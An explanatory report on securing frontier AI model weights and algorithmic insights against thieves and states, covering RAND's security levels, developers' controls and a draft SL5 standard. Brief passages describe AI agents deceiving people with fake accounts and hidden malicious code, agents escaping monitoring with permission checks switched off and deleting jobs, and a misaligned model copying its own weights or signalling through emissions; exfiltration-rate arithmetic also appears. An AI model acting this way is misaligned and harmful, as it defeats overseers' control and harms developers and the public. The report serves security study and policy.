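# Treating a powerful AI model as a contested asset or as ordinary software

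## What is being protected, and from whom

The AI models behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on computers that their developers control. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, but the model stays on those computers. Keeping it there is a large part of AI security, and people who work on the problem disagree about how much protection the most capable models need. Some would guard a model the way a well-run technology company guards its most valuable software, while others would guard it the way a government guards something that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal. The choice affects who in a laboratory can access the model, how the company vets and monitors its staff, how freely researchers can talk, and how much money and time security takes.

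### Weights and insights

Physically, a model is a very large file of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output, and the final numbers, called the model weights, hold what the model has learned. Much of the vocabulary for protecting them comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024). The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but can perhaps work out the architecture from the file.

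The developer's controls also don't apply to a stolen copy. The filters that block dangerous requests, the usage logs and the power to close an account work only when people use the model through the developer's service. The developer also cannot recall a copy once it has been stolen.

The thief's main difficulty is the size of the file. The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, run to terabytes, and most people who use a model need only its answers. A developer can therefore keep the weights in a few places and limit how much data leaves them. RAND describes one option that gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than eighty years to copy out a one-terabyte model, and fifty working together would need twenty months. But a thief might settle for a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND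 advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller, which fifty researchers could copy out in two months or less.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier RAND framework to cover them. It uses an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. One training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memories of a dozen engineers. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that even the attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

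A cap on outgoing data cannot stop someone from sharing an insight in conversation at a party. Protecting insights depends on limiting what each person knows. Under the need-to-know rule, people get access to information only if they are trustworthy and their task requires it. A compartment is a body of information open only to the people on its list, so that someone who betrays one project cannot give away the rest.

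Weights and insights are also useful to different thieves. Anyone who can pay for the computers to run a stolen weight file can use it immediately. A stolen insight can improve every later model the thief builds, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build one. A criminal gang could use stolen weights but would probably have to sell stolen insights, while a state with its own AI industry could use both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its insights. Higher protection for insights disrupts daily work more because it mostly restricts conversations, documents and people.

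### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers by what they can bring to a single operation and pairs each class with a security level (SL) that should stop it.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
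| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| 4 | A hundred specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with state resources | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

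Class 3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders, meaning anyone with authorized access who could misuse it, willingly, under pressure or by mistake. A disgruntled employee has far less than a million dollars but already has a badge and a login. RAND groups insiders with the syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment. Level 3 is therefore the first to include an insider threat program, an organized effort to screen, monitor and support people with access and to limit what any one of them can do. An employee who acts for a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against, because classes 4 and 5 include professional recruiters of agents, and the report's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

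A class 4 attacker has ten times the budget of a class 3 attacker, but the larger difference is that it has state backing, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Classes 4 and 5 differ mainly in how highly the state prioritizes the operation. The top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred class 4 operations a year, but only a few of class 5. A developer that aims for level 5 is in effect assuming that its model will be among a great power's highest-priority targets. The dollar figures may overstate the cost of attacks, because states reuse tools and access they have already paid for.

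RAND words its upper security levels carefully. A level 3 system "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and a level 4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". The wording for level 5 is more tentative, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by ...". RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

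The scale is based on interviews with 32 experts, among them government security officials, senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. RAND compiled 38 attack routes, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps and armed break-ins, and looked for a real case of each, though a few rest on expert testimony or close analogies. The experts helped score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks, and later made adjustments for factors such as the need for overlapping defenses. Eight routes scored 1 for the first three classes and higher for class 4 or 5, so a company that prepares only for criminals and ordinary insiders has little reason to guard against them.

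All of this is expert judgment, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. On levels 4 and 5, their views ranged from thinking that level 3 measures would hold off every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. The levels are a useful common language, but a developer that installs every level 4 measure is relying only on informed opinion that they would work.

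### Two postures

The ordinary-software posture protects a model with strong commercial security against criminals, competitors and typical insiders. It corresponds roughly to level 3 on the scale above. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, the safeguards around Claude Opus 4. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and its more than 100 measures mainly targeted what it called "sophisticated non-state actors". Its policy also covered broad state campaigns that use known techniques, but not insiders whom a state had compromised.

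Treating a model as a contested asset means assuming that a capable state has made stealing or sabotaging it a priority. The most explicit statement of this position is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a nonprofit task force that works with staff from AI companies and government. The draft takes as its adversary RAND's class 5, an attacker with about a thousand people, years of work and up to a billion dollars. Its main case is a laboratory close to automating AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues argue that at that point the company earns more by using the model for internal research than by serving customers with it, and a rival state has reason to steal the model or stop the company from using it.

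The two approaches use many of the same security tools. In 2025, Anthropic already required two people to authorize access to model weights and had begun to limit outgoing data. A company's posture is therefore shown by which people it intends to stop, not by which security products it uses.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a researcher wants to copy a new model's weights to a test cluster, a group of machines for running experiments. We can trace what happens to her request using RAND's lists of measures for each level.

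At level 2, which does not account for insiders, she can send the weights to another server on the internal network without involving a second person. She confirms her identity with a hardware key, the system records her action in a log that nobody can edit, and the weights stay encrypted during the transfer. She can start work the same day.

Level 3 is the strongest form of the ordinary-software posture. She probably cannot make the copy herself, because at most twenty people are able to. Security staff must review the copy first, and several people must approve it, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, which may mean a significant delay. She also could not put the copy on a test cluster shared with other projects, because machines that hold weights are not allowed to run less secure work. She may well end up without a copy and run her experiments through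 a restricted interface to the original.

The two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to approve or carry out a sensitive action together, is therefore already in use even without assuming that the attacker is a hostile state. Treating the model as a contested asset adds physical controls. At level 4, the weights sit in an isolated installation, and hardware limits how much data can leave it, for example to 5 percent of the model's size per year. At that rate, her copy would take twenty years, regardless of who approved it. The log, which hardware protects from tampering, records who entered the room as well as who used the system.

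At level 5, the protected system has an air gap, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world. An air gap makes an attack harder but not impossible, and the 38 routes include ways of crossing one. Nobody works with the system alone. Under the draft standard of Thiergart and colleagues, at least one of the two people who approve the copy must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. The test cluster must also be inside a sealed zone for weights, within a single building. No network directly connects these zones, so the copy travels between buildings on encrypted physical media. When it arrives, the researcher may run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and so cannot try things at the keyboard as usual.

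When an organization treats a powerful AI model as ordinary software, the people who handle an employee's request mostly want to know whether she has a good reason for it. If the organization treats the model as a contested asset, they also have to consider that she or one of her approvers may be working for someone else, or that someone else may control her laptop.

### Theft, sabotage and misuse of access

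If the copy goes through and the researcher does mean harm, she can steal the weights by taking them out of the company. She can also sabotage the model by altering it or its training data so that it fails or behaves badly when someone gives it a certain cue. Or she can leave everything in place and misuse her access, using the model in a way the company never allowed.

A defense against theft may be worthless against sabotage. Limits on outgoing data work against theft because the thief must move a huge file out, but sabotage travels inward and can be tiny. RAND's levels measure only protection against theft, and its report excludes the model's integrity and the misuse of legitimate access. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect integrity and availability, which sabotage attacks, as well as confidentiality, which theft violates. They would hold all outside data in a separate area until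 it passes screening, though they concede that the best screening available cannot reliably catch a sophisticated adversary's work.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the second model's abilities without access to its weights. A paying customer can try it through an ordinary account, so it is both a misuse of access and something like theft. RAND includes it among the 38 routes. An air gap doesn't prevent this as long as the company sells the model's answers to the public.

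Thiergart and colleagues also count the model itself as a potential insider threat. An AI system whose goals have diverged from its developer's might use its authorized access to sabotage research or try to copy its own weights outside the developer's systems. Their draft doesn't yet contain measures specific to that case, though they expect the defenses against states to cover much of it.

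## The case for strong commercial security

Companies that sell access to frontier models mostly secure them like ordinary software. Supporters of this approach argue that a model loses its lead within months, that competitors reach similar abilities anyway, and that a product with millions of users has to stay online. They also argue that good commercial controls stop most of the attacks companies face, while defenses against a state would slow one company more than its rivals and might still fail. Different people make different parts of this argument, and some of the best evidence for it comes from critics who want much tighter security.

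### What developers do now

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on the weights of its stronger models. A hypothetical break-in shows how they work together. Suppose a criminal gang tricks an engineer into typing her password into a fake login page. The gang can't log in with the password alone, because she also uses a hardware key that works only with the genuine site. If the gang instead steals the digital token that keeps her logged in, Anthropic's systems still refuse sensitive operations from any network location the company hasn't approved, and the most privileged cloud logins last only an hour.

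The gang might do better by taking over her laptop, since only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights. But the laptop runs only software that Anthropic has cleared in advance, and the gang still needs a second employee to approve access to the weights. It cannot save them to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. A limit on outgoing traffic slows the copying of a multi-terabyte file, which gives a central monitoring system time to flag unusual activity. Barriers between networks also make it harder to reach the weights from a less sensitive system.

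Most of this is good corporate practice, and Anthropic tries to align it with general standards such as ISO 27001. But a state's intelligence service could get around it by exploiting flaws in several of these layers that the software's makers have not discovered (zero-days), or by recruiting the second employee. State programs that specifically target Anthropic are "explicitly out of scope" in the February report, as are about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic says that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

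"Sophisticated" here covers any insider, however unskilled, who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Read literally, the definition could also include technicians at the cloud companies whose machines run the models.

Anthropic repeated the exclusions in its next risk report, published in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's digest of the document, sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days remain out of scope, and Anthropic believes that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop them. The company again lists ten controls but withholds its caveats on six, without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work in practice. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable list of attackers that its security does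 not cover.

Outsiders do test parts of these systems. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the pipeline Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) described a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting program, in which outsiders look for flaws for a company to fix. Such tests are narrower than an audit. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an external review of the whole risk report but had not done so for the August edition, as the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

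### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Reuters, in an article The Jerusalem Post published as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, said it could not independently verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, who once served on the National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers this well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, also reported criticism from Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts whom RAND thanked in its 2024 study. She sees a mismatch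 between how the laboratories talk about risk and what they spend on security. She thinks they could do much more and that governments should require it.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterized the assessments and said RAND had done them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, since an assessor without such access can overlook a control that works or credit one that doesn't. But it matters mainly for whether the company fully meets level 3, because Anthropic's own reports already exclude the attackers that define levels 4 and 5.

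Even on level 3, Anthropic's wording seems to support Rosen. Level 3 is supposed to stop a disgruntled employee, but if that employee can request access to a machine that processes weights, Anthropic counts them as a sophisticated insider and leaves the threat out of scope.

### A lead that lasts months

How much it matters that a state could steal the weights depends partly on how long they stay valuable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI). METR was not making an argument about security, but its estimate is good evidence that stolen weights now lose their value sooner. At double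 the speed, a stolen model falls a given distance behind the frontier in half the time, so a state that spends a year on an operation may get a model that its developer has already replaced.

The argument is stronger for commercial value than for danger. A commercial lead is relative, so it shrinks when a better model appears. A model that can help someone design a pathogen can still do so after its developer has replaced it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, lists novel pandemics and faster cyberattacks as possible consequences of theft, and neither requires the thief to have the newest model.

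Faster AI progress may also make it more valuable to possess a leading model for even a few months. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A rival that stole a model capable of doing AI research could use it to build better models, which it would still have after the stolen one became obsolete.

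A model's apparent lead depends on what is measured. Mowshowitz puts the lead of Anthropic's internal Model 2 at only about a month of progress on a general index of capability. But on a test of how well models substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, while Mythos 5, the strongest model available outside the company at the time, scored 50.3 percent. A rival laboratory would probably care more about the second result.

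Those who still favor commercial security can answer that dangerous abilities spread even without theft. Anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and Mowshowitz noted that it could compromise the Firefox browser. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rates it as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, guarding Mythos 5 from Chinese intelligence protects little that China doesn't already have.

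Abilities can also spread through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement on tests of coding, cyberattack or biology. To make transcripts less useful, it summarizes the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase the text the main model writes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defenses by training other models on transcripts from its live service. The benefit to the copier dropped clearly in coding and cyberattack, but the biology results were mixed, and the company calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

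Yet the developers act as if a few months matter. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 off general release because of its hacking ability and started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access so that they can secure critical software first. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Both companies gave up sales to give defenders a head start, which a thief with the weights could eliminate. Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes easier routes such as distillation, so better defenses against distillation strengthen the case for protecting the weights.

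### A product that has to stay online

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for wide access and rejects confining frontier cyber capabilities to a few selected organizations. In its view, national resilience depends on many defenders, including banks, cloud companies, local governments and hospitals' software suppliers, and they can't use a model that is locked away.

A popular model needs many groups of machines to answer requests, and each group must hold a copy of the weights in working memory. In February 2026, customers could reach Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as directly from Anthropic. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

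However, customers need only the model's answers, and a tight limit on outgoing data can let those through while holding back the model file. A developer can also keep its best model away from customers altogether. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, running AI agents and generating data, much as Thiergart and colleagues expect of a laboratory close to automating research. Heavy internal use still requires hundreds or thousands of connections to the machines that run the model, though a company can vet its employees in a way it cannot vet the public.

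Restricting a model's release doesn't always reduce the exposure of its weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, but the model it sold to the public, Fable 5, has identical weights. The two differ in their classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights from a public-facing server would therefore have the weights of Mythos 5, without the classifiers.

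Anthropic already runs its Claude Gov models in more isolated conditions. They operate in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and an approved network. So a frontier company can serve customers inside a closed system, at least on a small scale. But in February 2026, Anthropic was not monitoring how those customers used the models, so isolating models to protect them from spies may make misuse harder to detect.

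### Which attacks the controls stop

An incident from April 2026 partly supports Anthropic's claim that its controls protect weights against most attackers. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let their software send requests to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The contractors never reached any weights, but the controls on who could use the models failed. The key had worked for about two weeks before Anthropic learned about the access, which it then shut off within 90 minutes.

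Controls centered on weights also do less to protect algorithmic insights, which staff often share over chat. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. In October 2026, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that friendly hackers had reached Anthropic's workspace on Slack, a commercial chat service, through flaws in other companies' products. It added that OpenAI and Anthropic both rely mainly on Slack because nobody has had time to find something better.

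Critics worry more broadly that the ordinary attacker is changing. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The cases involved Anthropic's weaker models, and the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other organizations similarly warned in an open letter that AI is making advanced hacking skills cheaper, as covered in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*.

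An experiment in July 2026 showed some of those skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with open internet access and some safeguards removed. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent opened accounts under false identities, offered an open-source project a working bug fix with malicious code hidden inside it, and used a second account to make the change look approved. The agent was no expert, since it had picked the wrong project. Still, tampering with software that other people trust is one of the routes into a company that used to require skilled people and time. If AI supplies the skill, some class 3 attackers may soon be able to do what once took a class 4 budget, and a defense built to stop criminals would have to keep improving to go on stopping them.

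Companies also find it hard to know how many attacks their controls stop, because they can count only the ones they notice. Anthropic's monitors check some kinds of internal AI activity completely but sample others at 0.2 percent or less. In one case, an employee's agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, outside all monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of it from the missing jobs. A thief who copied a file would leave less to notice, so a lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened.

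### The price of stopping a state

Much of the evidence that state-proof security is expensive comes from people who advocate it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and massive investment. It argues that companies have poor incentives to do this alone. A company that pays for level 5 releases its models later and can lose customers to a competitor that stays at level 3.

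Whether the trade is worth making depends heavily on how much the security slows the developer's work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and state-proof security would slow its work by a tenth. Over a year it would lose a little more than one month of progress, whereas a theft that handed its best model to the rival would erase the full six-month lead. The security is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a theft by more than about 20 percentage points a year. If it slowed the work by half, the developer would lose six months, as much as it would lose from the theft, so it could not come out ahead however much the security reduced the risk. This calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, which a government has much more reason to count than a company does.

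Neuberger's proposal addresses part of the problem. If a government required the same security of every frontier developer, no domestic company would lose ground to another by complying, though foreign competitors could still pull ahead. The Forum post also supports government involvement, for its expertise as well as its money, but acknowledges that it brings risks.

If the most pessimistic experts RAND interviewed are right, money and time may not be enough to stop a top state. Recent news gives their view some support. On the same day as the *Financial Times* story, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. They had allegedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can hit many organizations in quick succession. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters could not verify this report either,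 and China has historically denied such accusations. If the report is accurate, the hackers got past agencies with decades of experience in keeping secrets, and a company that answers questions from the public all day has a harder job than those agencies do.

But a defense can be worth having even if the strongest attacker can beat it. A leading cyber power can mount only a few class 5 operations a year, so a developer that stopped everything below that class would force a state to use one of them on the model and leave some other target alone. And a company that believes it cannot protect a model whose theft would be catastrophic has a reason to delay training that model, as well as a reason to doubt that better security would help.

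## The case for security against states

People who want frontier models guarded against states argue that a company left to itself will spend too little on preventing theft. They say that a theft is permanent and that the public would bear most of the damage, which a company ignores if it weighs the cost of security only against its own lost lead. They also argue that a model able to do AI research is worth more to a rival state than any product, and that losing one would use up time a careful developer could have spent on safety. Since March 2026 they have also had a draft design, the SL5 Standard, detailed enough to assess whether anyone could build it.

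### A loss nobody can undo

According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The models came from Meta and from the French developer Mistral. Neither leak is known to have caused a disaster, so they are good evidence that a leaked model stays leaked but little evidence of how much harm follows.

A recent warning about encryption illustrates the possible harm. On December 2, 2026, as Faisal reported, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organizations to move to newer encryption as soon as possible. The NSA also says adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

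Suppose a foreign intelligence service recorded an embassy's encrypted messages in 2024 and steals one of these discoveries in 2027. By then the embassy may have changed its encryption, which protects its new messages but not the recorded ones. The service would not need the model's weights, because the discovery would be enough.

A developer has reason to err on the side of too much security because it can later relax an unnecessary rule but can't retrieve a stolen model. However, it also can't recover the months it spends on security, and a rival may use that time to catch up.

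### Why a company would spend too little

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to expect companies to underinvest in security. Nevo proposes a national program to develop the missing security technology within two to three years.

The first reason is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from an attack on its model. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor, a hidden way to make a model misbehave, and saves it for a war. The sabotage costs the developer nothing in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it.

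Security can be worth far more to society than to the developer paying for it. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and a security program would lower the chance of theft by 5 percentage points a year. The program would save the developer an expected $500 million a year and society, including the developer, $5 billion. If it costs $1 billion a year, the developer has a sound business reason to refuse it, even though it is worth five times its price to society.

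The second reason is that a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' public commitments. At the time, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The assessments reported in December 2026 put OpenAI at or near level 3, so written commitments may understate what a company does.

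Each company's security team draws up its own list of threats. RAND also argues that this is reasonable while only the company's money is at stake, but that when a theft could harm the public, one team's unusual view of the risk affects people who had no say in it.

An Illinois law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft of and tampering with model weights (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). Whether the law leads any company to prepare for attacks by a foreign intelligence service will depend on which safeguards the authorities accept as adequate. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the federal government to go further and treat laboratory security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business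 decision.

### Stealing a researcher

A state that steals an ordinary AI product gets roughly what paying customers already have, without the safeguards. If the stolen model can do AI research, the state can also run as many copies as its chips allow and set them all to work as researchers on a better model.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Standard mainly for a laboratory close to that point. They cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2026 that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor. These are companies' forecasts about their own products, but Anthropic has since given investors a similar warning, which it has less reason to exaggerate.

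A state that stole the leading AI model could close its gap with the frontier almost at once. In *After Mythos*, a memo on national security and frontier AI, Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. They warn that access to weights, algorithmic insights or training data could let an adversary "compress R&D timelines".

The outcome after a theft depends largely on chips. A thief with a fifth of the leader's computing power would start level but could run only about a fifth as many automated researchers, so it would probably fall behind again. A theft would also save less time if the gap has narrowed since the memo, as the abilities of GLM-5.3 suggest it may have. That may not apply to a laboratory's unreleased models, which can be further ahead than anything a rival can see.

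Foreign intelligence services are at least paying attention to particular models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, September 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen was describing a danger to China, not a plan to steal anything.

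Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, connected theft to safety in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought the leading laboratories were then protecting their secrets little better than an ordinary startup would. He worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before it began to speed up research, because even a thief that had been far behind could then begin the same process. He argued that the leading country needs enough of a lead to slow down if a model proves hard to control, and that a theft would remove that lead.

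Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and wants to spend three months testing a model before using it to build the next one. It can do that and still be five months ahead. But if a rival has stolen the model and carries on without testing, the same three months put the leader three months behind, so it will be under strong pressure to skip the tests.

This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety and that the thief would be less careful. Some evidence supports the first assumption, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from general release and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra. But the companies gave up fairly little through those delays compared with what they would lose by pausing research that was about to accelerate, and no company has yet shown that it would pause such research.

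### Inside the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard is a set of additions to a catalog of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. The March 2026 draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but this does not imply that they endorse the draft.

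The assumed attacker is RAND's class 5, with about a thousand specialists, up to $1 billion, and access to other systems that its government has built up over decades. A developer therefore has to assume that any single product may contain a flaw its maker doesn't know about, that a chip may have been altered in the factory, and that a colleague may be an agent. Each layer of security has to hold after another has failed. RAND's description of security level 5 specifies eight independent layers, compared with two at level 3.

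The draft places every machine on the protected network in a "Red Zone", built to an applicable subset of the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproof barrier, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from following a colleague in. Only staff from the most heavily vetted tier may enter without an escort. Nobody may bring in phones, cameras, microphones or wireless devices.

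The building also has to block radio signals. Computers give off faint electromagnetic emissions, and someone with good equipment can sometimes use them to work out what a machine is processing. The rooms are therefore shielded, and their power supply is filtered so that nobody can learn anything from fluctuations on the line. Racks that process the weights get a second shield, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues want this partly because an advanced model could perhaps vary its machine's emissions to send a message out.

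The air-gapped network is inside these rooms. It can extend over several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, if each building follows the same rules. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. A state that has found a flaw in one device, or has persuaded its maker to insert one, would still have to get past the other device.

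The weights are kept deeper still, in sealed zones that the draft calls Weight Enclaves. All work that needs direct access to a protected model happens there, including training, fine-tuning and running the model, and studying its internal workings. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and the signature lets a machine confirm that nobody has changed the code since it was approved.

Automated research could easily overwhelm the approval process, because a model may write far more experimental code than people can check. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let model-written experiments run without full human review, but only on confined machines outside the enclaves. Those machines remain on the air-gapped network and have few privileges. A malicious experiment could still do damage there, but it would have to cross one boundary to reach the weights and another to reach the outside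 world.

The last layer is the AI chip. In an ordinary server, a central processor manages the AI chips and can usually read their memory, so an attacker who controls the processor can read the weights. In the draft's design, the AI chip instead receives encrypted data, blocks the server from its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypts the results before letting the server back in.

An attacker who takes over the server or taps the cable between two chips would then see only encrypted data. The chip also won't run an attacker's program, because the program lacks a valid signature. Before anyone sends it data, the chip uses a key fixed in its hardware to prove which chip it is and what software it started with. An attacker could still physically open the chip, which has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. The draft therefore calls for hardware that detects tampering and may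 respond by erasing what it holds.

### How quickly a model can leave

If all of this fails, the enclave still limits how fast data can get out. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if an attacker controls every computer inside. The draft lets each developer set the limit, but we can work out what different limits would mean.

The time needed to copy out a model is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so copying it at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The table compares three speeds and shows how much ordinary text each could carry in a day, at about four bytes per token.

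| Outbound limit | Time to copy out 2 terabytes | Text it can carry per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2.7 trillion tokens |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 27 billion tokens |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 270 million tokens |

RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could make do with a compressed copy a tenth of the model's size. Stealing that copy would take six months instead of five years at the slowest limit, and less than two days instead of 18.5 at a faster limit. RAND's example of a level 4 limit is tighter still, at 5 percent of the model's size per year. For this model, that is about 25 kilobits per second, and even the compressed copy would take two years to steal.

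People inside the company would hardly notice a limit of 100 kilobits per second if they only read the model's answers. That limit allows each of a thousand researchers 270,000 tokens a day, or about 200,000 words.

The limit would constrain AI agents much sooner. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second uses 1,600 bits per second, so the limit supports only about 60 agents working around the clock. A laboratory that depends on automated research would want many more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving the systems that need the most data inside the enclave, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. If the answers make up a tenth of what the agents write, removing the rest lets the same limit support about 600 agents. The protected model could also send out only high-level plans for less capable models outside to carry out.

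A public service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes of legitimate text, twice the size of the model. Its connection has to carry at least 370 megabits per second on average, which is enough to send out the whole model in 12 hours. A thief who disguised the weights as 1 percent of the traffic would need 50 days. Spreading the service over many sites doesn't help much, since the thief can take a different piece of the model from each.

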